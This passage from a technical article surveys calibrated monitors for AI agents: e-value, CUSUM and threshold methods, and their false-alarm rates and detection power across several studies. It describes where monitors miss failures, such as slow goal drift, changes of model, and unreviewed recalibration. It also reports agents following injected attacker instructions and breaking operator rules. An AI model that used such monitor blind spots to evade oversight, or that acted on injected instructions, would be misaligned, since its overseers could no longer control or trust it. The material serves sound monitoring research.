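| 10% | 1.37 | 0.507 | 22% | 33 steps |
| 15% | 1.74 | 0.173 | 60% | 3 steps |

Above a flag rate of about 18%, no positive power works because the average logarithm of the multiplier is positive. Wealth therefore tends to grow during harmless behaviour, and a false alarm is certain if monitoring never ends.

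Over a single 20-step run, the alternative rule from the same example, which raises an alarm at step 20 if there are at least four flags, does no better than the e-value monitor. Its false alarm rate rises from 1.6% to 13.3%, compared with about 12% for the e-value monitor. Calibrating on whole runs does not protect against a change that affects every step.

*Anytime-Valid Evidence for Prespecified Predictive Corrections* (2026) shows that the false-alarm limit holds even when the model is wrong, as long as each step's expected multiplier is at most 1 under the true distribution. In the flag example, the limit holds under any shift that keeps the harmless flag rate at or below 5%.

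A team can also build in tolerance for some shift beforehand. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) constructs a test that remains valid if the distribution at each step moves by up to a preset total variation distance, even if the size and direction of the move depend on earlier data. That tolerance must be less than half the distance between the harmless and harmful distributions. In the flag example the distance is 0.35, so the test can tolerate a rise of just under 17.5 percentage points, but near that limit the bets provide almost no evidence.

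### The same error in an online FDR procedure

In an online FDR procedure, the damage depends on how many steps go into each e-value. The proof for Zhang and colleagues' e-LORD assumes that a harmless test's e-value averages at most 1. If it averages 1.37 given the earlier alarms, each harmless test contributes up to 1.37 times as much to the FDR bound, so a 10% target becomes a limit of 13.7%, however many tests the monitor runs. *Tiny but uniform improvements of adaptive BH procedures via compound e-values* (2026) proves a matching result for a batch of tests. If the e-values exceed their allowed average by a fraction $\varepsilon$, an FDR target of $\alpha$ becomes a limit of $\alpha(1+\varepsilon)$.

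The factor of 1.37 applies only if each e-value comes from a single step. In the flag example, single-step e-values never exceed 8. With a 10% target, e-LORD requires an e-value of at least 10 for its first alarm, so the monitor would never raise one.

A practical monitor would multiply the evidence from all the steps in a run. Over 20 steps, the average e-value of a harmless run would then be $1.37^{20}$, which is more than 500. Multiplying a 10% false alarm target by that average gives a bound far above 100%, so the guarantee no longer limits the false alarm rate.

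The actual rate of false alarms also rises sharply at strict test levels. A 20-step run needs seven flags to end with an e-value of 1,000. When the rate of flags on harmless steps doubles, the share of harmless runs with at least seven flags rises from about 0.003% to 0.24%, a seventyfold increase.

### Thresholds that missed their target on agents

Gao's audit directly tests whether calibrated thresholds carry over to new agent tasks. Its monitors used activation probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal numbers as it processes text. Gao compared these monitors with ones that used only visible information, such as the conversation so far, and with joint monitors that used both.

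The agent in the AgentDojo test ran on the open model Qwen2.5-7B. After the agent read a tool result containing an attacker's instructions, the monitor predicted whether the agent would carry them out. Gao let the agent attempt each case ten times and counted a false alarm if any harmless attempt in the case crossed the threshold. Gao set the thresholds using 100 calibration cases and tested them on different user tasks.

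| Monitor and setting | Cases with a false alarm | Harmful cases detected |
|---|---|---|
| Visible information, 10% limit | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Activations at the last token, 10% limit | 14 of 75 (18.7%) | 20 of 38 |
| Both combined, 10% limit | 15 of 75 (20.0%) | 22 of 38 |
| Average activations, 10% limit | 0 of 75 | 4 of 38 |
| Average activations, 5% limit | 0 of 75 | 0 of 38 |

The first three monitors, including the one that did not use the model's internals, had nearly twice as many false alarms as their limit allowed. This suggests that the new tasks, not a flaw in the probes, caused the excess. The monitor that used average activations stayed within its limits but missed all 38 harmful cases at its 5% setting, despite an AUROC of 0.92.

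AUROC measures how often a harmful attempt outscores a harmless one. It is the area under a curve that plots power against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. But under a strict limit on false alarms, the threshold depends only on the highest harmless scores. Suppose 8% of harmless attempts score above every harmful one, and the other 92% score below every harmful one. The AUROC is 0.92, but a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% must lie above every harmful score, so it catches no harmful attempts.

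Gao's AUROC and thresholds also used different units. The AUROC compared single attempts, while each threshold had to account for the highest score among a case's harmless attempts.

An exploratory test on another data set showed that improving detection at a strict false-alarm limit can lower the AUROC. Gao trained a monitor to predict a language model's refusals, focusing on the range with few false alarms. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% limit its detection rate rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt at the 5% limit reduced detection.

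The AgentDojo samples were small. The 95% confidence interval for 14 false alarms in 75 cases runs from 10.6% to 29.3%, which only just excludes the 10% limit. Detecting none of 38 harmful cases is consistent with a true detection rate of up to about 9%. Gao had planned for at least 40 harmful cases, so Gao labelled the test as having insufficient support.

The size of the excess also depended on the number of attempts per case, which was ten. When Gao recalibrated the visible-information and combined monitors for one, three or five attempts, their false alarm rates at the 10% setting were between 8.8% and 12.7%. So the false alarm rate probably would not double at a company whose agents rarely retry tasks.

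In two further tests, which did not involve agent runs, the combined monitors stayed within their false alarm limits. At a 10% limit, the monitor for high-stakes requests had a false alarm rate of 2.3% and detected 74% of its target cases, while the one that predicted refusals had a rate of 9.1% and detected 78%. The limits can therefore hold on new data, but the AgentDojo result shows that a team can't assume they will when the tasks change.

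The web-agent monitor discussed earlier ranked cases well, with an AUROC of 0.874 on ST-WebAgentBench. It still abstained because Gao had only 23 harmless task templates, too few to calibrate it.

Even enough calibration data doesn't guarantee a useful threshold. Huang and colleagues built 48 monitors that sorted agent runs into a few risk states, with a 10% limit on false alarms. Twenty-five of them never raised an alarm in testing, including all 12 on the web benchmark WebArena. Successful agent runs in the calibration data had reached the highest-risk state so often that no threshold within the limit could flag it.

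### What recalibration costs

When harmless behaviour has changed, the threshold can be reset using recent runs. Fresh data is especially important after a model update. Dubey and Huo replaced the model in their question-answering service with a smaller one and aimed for a miss rate of 10%. The miss rate was 16.4% with a threshold calibrated on the old model's scores, but averaged 9.9% when they recalibrated using 100 newly labelled questions scored by the new model.

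Each refit starts a new guarantee, with its own chance of an unlucky calibration set. If each of 100 independent refits has a 5% chance of producing a threshold that is too low, the chance that at least one does is

$$1 - 0.95^{100} = 99.4\%.$$

A team that recalibrates weekly reaches 93% within a year. Dubey and Huo divide one error budget among all the refits, including any that the team tries and discards. Splitting a total of 5% equally over 100 refits keeps the overall chance below 5%.

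Splitting the allowed error among many thresholds only moderately increases the number of harmless runs each one needs, because that number grows logarithmically as the allowed error shrinks. For a 5% limit on false alarms, one threshold needs at least 59 harmless runs, and each of 52 weekly thresholds with a shared budget needs at least 136. If the team doesn't know how often it will recalibrate, it can give refit $r$ a share of $6/(\pi^2 r^2)$ of the total error budget. The fifty-second refit then needs at least 223 runs.

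Errors add up like this only if the team promises that every threshold will be good. The average guarantee from conformal risk control doesn't weaken with more refits, as long as each week's runs are exchangeable with that week's calibration runs.

A shared budget doesn't help if the team uses the same runs both to choose a monitor and to calibrate it. The monitor that looks best on those runs may do so by chance, so its threshold will probably be too low. Dubey and Huo therefore require the team to choose first and then calibrate on fresh runs. The team may base its choice, including whether to recalibrate at all, on everything that happened before.

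Restarting a test martingale after each refit also adds up, because every restart brings a new chance of a false alarm. Dubey and Huo avoid this by carrying the wealth over. In their method, each refit certifies an upper limit on the miss rate, and the gambler bets that misses exceed the limit currently in force. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is then at most

$$\delta_e + \delta_{\mathrm{cal}},$$

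where $\delta_e$ is the budget for the betting and $\delta_{\mathrm{cal}}$ is the total budget for faulty calibrations. The number of refits has no effect on this limit.

Carrying the wealth over from one refit to the next also preserves evidence. In one of their simulations, the operator refitted the system every 100 questions while the miss rate exceeded the certified limit by four percentage points. A monitor that never reset its wealth detected the problem in 99.9% of streams. Two monitors that restarted at every refit, each time with a share of the budget, detected it in 4.5% and 0.6%.

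The certified limit loosens with more refits. With 1,000 labelled questions per refit and a 10% target, it rose from 12.1% to 15.0% over 100 refits, so it allowed somewhat more misses by the end. The method also needs the correct answer to every question it bets on, and each certificate assumes that the score distribution stays the same until the next refit.

Recalibrating on recent runs that nobody has reviewed is more dangerous. Suppose 2% of a fleet's recent runs are harmful and score higher than every harmless run. A team that wants a 1% false alarm rate sets its new threshold so that 1% of all recent runs exceed it. Half of the harmful runs then no longer trigger an alarm. The false alarm rate falls to zero, so the new threshold may look like an improvement.

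*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) measured this effect in simulated robot tasks, with a target false alarm rate of 10%. When the monitor updated its threshold only after successful runs, its false alarm rate was 8.2% and it flagged 94.1% of failing runs. Updating after every run lowered the false alarm rate to 0.5%, but the monitor then flagged only 29.4% of failing runs. Even with updates only after successful runs, false alarm rates reached 19% to 37% when several changes happened together and failures became common.

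If a team leaves every run that triggered an alarm out of the calibration set to keep out harmful runs, it also removes the harmless runs with the highest scores. Each new threshold is then too low, and the error grows with every recalibration. If a team starts with a 1% false alarm rate and recalibrates this way every week, about 41% of harmless runs will trigger an alarm after a year, even if the agent never changes. To prevent this, reviewers have to check the alarms and return the harmless runs to the calibration set. They also have to check a random sample of the runs that didn't trigger an alarm, because any harmful ones would otherwise count as harmless.

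## How the methods perform on AI agents

Several groups have tested these methods on recorded agent runs. The most direct comparisons are between a fixed threshold on a monitor's scores and evidence accumulated over a run, and their results conflict on which is better.

### E-valuator against a plain threshold

Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator, their e-value method, on six data sets, three of mathematics problems and three of other questions, including the medical ones mentioned earlier. Two of their three agents, Aviary and OctoTools, use tools, and Claude Haiku 3.5 monitored them by estimating the chance of success after each tool call. The third agent was Claude Sonnet 4 reasoning step by step, monitored by a process-reward model, which is trained to judge single reasoning steps. They calibrated the method on 20% of the runs, tested it on the other 80%, and repeated this for 50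 random splits.

These are the average results on HotpotQA with a 40% limit on false alarms:

| Monitor | Failing runs caught | Successful runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| E-valuator, calibrated threshold | 78% | 31% |
| Raw scores, calibrated threshold | 36% | 12% |
| Raw scores, alarm below 0.4 | 84% | 60% |
| Estimated wealth, alarm at 1/α | 84% | 41% |

E-valuator caught more than twice as many failing runs as the calibrated threshold on raw scores, and both kept false alarms within the limit. But E-valuator's false alarm rate was also much closer to the limit. The same calibration rule gave a rate of 31% for E-valuator's scores and 12% for the raw scores, probably because language models tend to give round numbers when asked for a probability. When many runs share a score, there may be no threshold that brings the false alarm rate close to the limit.

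Comparing the two scores at the same false alarm rate is fairer. The second and third rows of the table apply different thresholds to the same raw scores. If a team picked one of those thresholds at random for each run, choosing the looser one 40% of the time, it would flag about 31% of successful runs and catch about 55% of failing ones. E-valuator's 78% is still 23 points higher, so accumulating evidence did help here, but by much less than the 42-point gap in the table.

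The last row shows the estimated e-values without a calibrated threshold. This version also lowers the alarm level by a random factor at the final step, to use up some of the slack in Ville's inequality. It narrowly exceeded the limit on HotpotQA, and it controlled false alarms on two of the six data sets.

### Why another group found thresholds just as good

Schirmer and colleagues compared two versions of E-valuator with single thresholds on raw scores. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems that both groups used, a threshold with a high-probability guarantee caught about as many wrong solutions as the calibrated E-valuator and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through a solution. The uncalibrated E-valuator caught the most wrong solutions at strict false-alarm limits, but it was the version that exceeded its 5% and 10% limits on one of the two language models, Mistral-7B. That model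 solved only 26% of the problems, so it may have supplied too few correct solutions for the method to learn to recognize them.

The two groups used different scores, which probably explains part of the disagreement. Schirmer and colleagues scored the MATH solutions with a newer process-reward model. One wrong step can ruin a solution, and a good model gives that step a low score, so the lowest score already contains most of the evidence. Accumulating evidence across steps can help more when the individual scores are less informative.

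Two further tests by Schirmer and colleagues, on harmful text from chatbots, fit this explanation. The plain thresholds caught the most when the monitor had been trained for the exact task. E-valuator caught the most when the monitor was a general safety classifier, in a test on conversations where people tried to provoke a model into misbehaving.

Schirmer and colleagues also measured delay differently, averaging the share of a run completed before the alarm over only the failing runs that a monitor caught. Suppose there are 100 failing runs of ten steps each. Monitor A catches 40 of them at step 5. Monitor B catches the same 40 at step 5 and another 40 at step 9. B is never later than A, yet its average delay is 70% and A's is 50%. If missed runs count at their full length, B has the shorter average delay, at 7.6 steps compared with 8.0 for A.

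Sadhuka and colleagues reported the average number of steps before a failing run was rejected. On MATH with a 30% limit, the average was 5.5 for E-valuator and at least 6.8 for the other methods. The choice of measure may not fully explain the disagreement about speed, because the calibrated E-valuator and the high-probability threshold caught similar numbers of wrong solutions in the later study.

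E-valuator uses half of its labelled runs to learn how failing runs differ from successful ones, whereas a plain threshold can use all the successful runs for calibration. The threshold on HotpotQA left much of its false-alarm allowance unused. This was less likely with the process-reward model because its scores were continuous probabilities.

The choice of score affected power more than the choice of method. Schirmer and colleagues replaced the process-reward model with a signal that needs no separate model, the lowest probability that Mistral-7B itself assigned to any token in a step. At a limit of about 30%, this reduced power from over 90% to about 50% for all the methods.

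### Warning before a run fails

A fixed threshold can also use accumulated evidence if the score summarises the run so far. Huang and colleagues' monitor, PrefixGuard, updates such a summary after every step and estimates the chance that the run will fail within a chosen number of steps. They set each threshold by conformal calibration with a 10% limit on false alarms.

The table gives results for monitors that predict failure within three steps and for those that predict it at any later point. The lead is the share of a failing run that remained at the first alarm, averaged over all failing runs, with missed runs counted as zero.

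| Benchmark | Monitor predicts failure | Failing runs caught | Lead | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | within 3 steps | 51% | 4% | 7.4% |
| WebArena | at any time | 66% | 40% | 9.1% |
| τ²-Bench | within 3 steps | 99.7% | 17% | 12.3% |
| τ²-Bench | at any time | 88% | 55% | 10.8% |
| SkillsBench | within 3 steps | 74% | 6% | 9.0% |
| SkillsBench | at any time | 70% | 56% | 10.1% |
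| TerminalBench | within 3 steps | 96% | 22% | 9.5% |
| TerminalBench | at any time | 88% | 62% | 10.9% |

Predicting eventual failure gave much earlier warnings but usually caught fewer failing runs. On τ²-Bench, for example, the lead rose from 17% to 55%, while the share of failing runs caught fell by about 12 percentage points.

A monitor can have high power but raise its alarms too late to prevent some harms. A simple anomaly detector that counted the agent's activities caught every failing run on three of the four benchmarks, with false alarm rates below 10%. But its lead was only 4% to 8%, or one or two steps before the end of a run of average length. That may be enough to hold back a bad answer, but it is too late to prevent a harmful command earlier in the run.

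Huang and colleagues also tested how much the history of a run helps. In 21 of 24 settings, a predictor that used earlier steps ranked risky moments better than one with the same inputs that used only the current step. However, a simpler model that averaged the text features of all steps so far, ignoring their order, beat PrefixGuard in 15 of the 24. The benefit seems to come from using the whole run, and averaging the steps is often enough to get it.

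### What early stopping saves

One use of a monitor is to stop failing runs before they waste more computation. Skipping some tasks at random provides a useful baseline, because it saves about the same share of tokens as it loses of successes. (Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes.)

On MATH, E-valuator used 84% of the tokens and kept 86% of the correct answers, so accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would have kept about 84% of the correct answers. The raw-score monitors did worse than random skipping, needing more than 98% of the tokens to reach a similar accuracy, because an alarm near the end of a run saves almost no tokens. On the data set where Sadhuka and colleagues report its best result, E-valuator kept 90% of the original accuracy with 80% of the tokens.

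Chen and colleagues got a better result with the flag-counting monitor for coding agents described earlier. They ran a small open model, Ministral 3 8B, on the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, using 180 randomly chosen runs for learning and the other 120 for evaluation. A search over 5,356 simple conditions produced seven rules. On the evaluation runs, the monitor saved 34.46% of the tokens but stopped three successful runs, a false alarm rate of 13.64%.

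With only 22 successful runs, the 95% confidence interval for the false-alarm rate is about 3% to 35%. The monitor's settings allow for a rate of 11%, which would produce three or more false alarms in 22 runs 44% of the time. The rate on the learning runs was lower, at 1 in 34. The monitor may have fitted those runs too closely, though a difference this small could also be due to chance.

Of the runs that the monitor stopped, 91% were failing, but so were 82% of all the evaluation runs. The success rate was 18.3% across all runs and 21.6% among those the monitor let continue. The main comparison is with no early stopping. A cap on the number of steps, which Chen and colleagues describe as common practice, would be a harder test, because the longest runs tend to use the most tokens. The monitor can't act before step 50, so it can save money but would do little against a harmful command early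 in a run.

### CUSUM alarms and a change of model

In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested CUSUM alarms on 2,823 agent runs and measured what happens when the agent's underlying model changes. The monitor uses earlier steps to predict the features of the next one, including its text, the language model's uncertainty and details of the tool call. A CUSUM then adds up how far the steps depart from these predictions. Dubey calibrated the alarm threshold using the highest totals that healthy runs reached.

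Dubey deliberately caused most of the failures, so we know when those began. Across nine sets of runs, the monitor caught 48% to 100% of agents stuck in loops and 17% to 100% of cascading tool errors. It did poorly when a tool returned bad data and the agent carried on as usual, catching at most 20% of cases with a wrong document and at most 50% of cases with malformed data.

The CUSUM monitor caught more failures than a detector with no memory, and its advantage grew the longer a run continued after the failure began. The gap was 9 percentage points when the run lasted no more than three further steps, 14 points with four to eight, and 40 with nine or more. This supports accumulating evidence over time, but accumulation explains only part of the advantage. Dubey found that most of it came from keeping a separate total for each group of features and using the highest.

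All the monitors that measured surprise step by step missed slow changes of goal, although the main one caught 66% to 86% of abrupt changes in four of five sets. A prediction based on the run's own recent steps is a kind of moving baseline, so it shifts along with gradual drift.

Dubey then calibrated the monitor on runs by Qwen2.5 7B and used it on Llama 3.1 8B, with matching tasks and tools. The monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs. Its AUROC was 0.527, barely better than chance, but rose to 0.885 after recalibration on the new model. Changing the model therefore made the monitor worse at ranking runs and also made its threshold wrong, so adjusting the threshold alone would not have fixed it.

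Recalibration did not always work. When the agent ran at a high temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, the monitor still raised false alarms on 36% of healthy runs after recalibration at that temperature.

Simple checks without any learned threshold did better than the monitor where the task allowed them. One recalculated the agent's stated total from the tool results, and another checked that the agent had made every required call. On runs that Dubey collected after finalizing the checks, they together caught 93% of failures and raised no false alarms on 64 successful runs. Both methods were tested on the earlier runs, where the monitor caught 54% of failures and flagged 11 of 63 successful runs. The checks also worked unchanged on Llama 3.1 8B, where they caught all 110 failures and raised no false alarms on ten successful runs.

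Zero false alarms in 64 runs is still compatible with a true rate of up to 4.6%. A third check tests whether a tool result has a form that the tool can return. It raised no alarms on 1,825 healthy runs, which puts its false alarm rate below about 0.16%, at 95% confidence, for runs like these. All of these checks depend on knowing what a correct run must contain, which is easier for an invoice total than for an open-ended research task.

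### Checks that run every day

Operators may also run drift detectors, which compare a recent batch of data with a reference sample. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* (2026) examines false alarms from five common detectors under continuous monitoring. The paper is about machine-learning systems in general, not agents, but a team monitoring an agent's inputs or scores would face the same problem.

One of the five, the population stability index (PSI), raised frequent false alarms on small batches and improved substantially above about 200 samples. PSI sorts the data into bins and compares the share of data in each bin between the two samples. If nothing has changed and the reference sample is large, its average value with $k$ bins is roughly

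$$\frac{k-1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the batch size. With ten bins, that gives 0.18 for a batch of 50 and 0.045 for a batch of 200. A common rule of thumb treats values above 0.1 as a sign of drift, so batches of 50 would often look as if they had drifted. Three of the other detectors were more reliable than PSI with little data, but their false positive rates kept fluctuating at every batch size.

Checking more features causes more false alarms, just as checking more steps does. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* reports that a Bonferroni correction, which divides the error limit by the number of tests, reduced false positives but often made the detectors miss real changes. If one of 20 features shifts by three standard errors, dividing a 1% error limit by 20 lowers a one-sided test's chance of detecting the shift from 75% to 39%.

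### How far the evidence reaches

Most of these tests checked the guarantees under conditions where they should hold. Sadhuka et al. and Chen et al. split one collection of runs at random. Schirmer et al. assumed that calibration and test data came from the same distribution. Huang et al. ensured that every test task also appeared in training, and they note that performance on unseen tasks and agents remains unmeasured. Tests that changed the model or the tasks had much worse results. Dubey found 75% false alarms with a new model, and Gao's audit found nearly twice the permitted rate on new tasks.

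The studies of tool-using agents mostly measured task failure, which is a poor proxy for harm. Huang and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five shop rules, such as sending refunds only to an allowed payment method. Agents broke at least one rule in 21 of the 265 runs that passed the benchmark and 19 of the 94 that failed it. If researchers used task success to score a perfect monitor for these violations, it would therefore seem to have a false alarm rate of 7.9% and a power of only 20%.

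Dubey ran one test on agent runs labeled safe or unsafe, using 604 runs from the ATBench benchmark. The CUSUM monitor caught 31% of the unsafe runs. It caught about half of those in which the agent took actions beyond its authority, but only 4% of those in which the agent gave inaccurate information.

Figures from deployed monitors are hard to compare with these results because they are measured differently. Anthropic's 0.4% false positive rate, for example, is per tool call, while the studies above report rates per run. If each step were one independent tool call, a 0.4% rate would falsely flag about 6% of runs of average length in τ²-Bench and 14% in TerminalBench. Those rates are close to the 10% limit that Huang and colleagues used. Anthropic's figure is also the rate after the classifier re-examines its own flags, not the rate for the first, fast filter.

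The benefit of a second stage of review depends on the reviewer's accuracy. Dubey simulated a system that sent suspicious steps to a language model acting as a judge. When the judge was assumed to catch 90% of failures, the system kept 82% of the detections that judging every step would have produced. A real judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, caught only 55% of failures in a labelled sample and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. With those rates, the simulated system kept 43% of the detections. The judge and the monitor had different weaknesses. The judge caught every change of goal but only 18% of cases with corrupted context, while the monitor caught all the cases with corrupted context.

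None of these studies tested an online FDR procedure on a live stream of agent runs, but their results illustrate how much the false discovery rate depends on the share of bad runs. The PrefixGuard monitors that predicted eventual failure had similar false alarm rates on WebArena and τ²-Bench. However, about 4% of their alarms were false on WebArena, where 78% of the test runs failed, compared with about 19% on τ²-Bench, where 34% failed.

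### A test that could decide between the methods

A decisive comparison would run every method on the same scores from the same stream of agent runs, in chronological order. The stream would include changes at known times, some harmless, such as a new tool or a model update, and some harmful, such as an attack or a slow drift towards unauthorised actions. Reviewers would label harm separately from task success. Every method would start with the same labelled runs from before the first change, and later labels would arrive with a realistic delay. Methods that can't use the later labels would run without them, and the report would state how many labels each of the others used.

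Researchers would check whether each method's false alarm rate stays within the preset limit after each change. Separately, they would compare how much harm the methods catch at the same actual false alarm rate, which avoids the problem in the HotpotQA comparison. Delay should be measured over all harmful runs, including missed ones, so that a monitor isn't penalised for catching difficult cases late.

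The test would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 2% false alarm rate from a 1% limit, researchers need about 1,000 independent harmless runs in each period between changes. Repeated attempts at SkillsBench's 89 tasks would not provide that many independent runs. With 100 harmful runs per period, an estimate of 50% power would still be uncertain by about ten points either way. At a realistic rate of harm, such as one run in 10,000, collecting those 100 harmful runs would take about a million runs.

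As with the taxi data, researchers can't tell from one stream whether a method controls the FDR or the chance of ever raising a false alarm. They would need to repeat the test on many fleets or build many streams from recorded runs, keeping related runs together to preserve their dependence. They also can't tell from recorded runs what an agent would have done after an alarm. Dubey measured this by returning 55 failing runs to an earlier step and letting the agent continue. Telling the agent which check had failed rescued 45% of the runs, while simply trying again rescued 16%.
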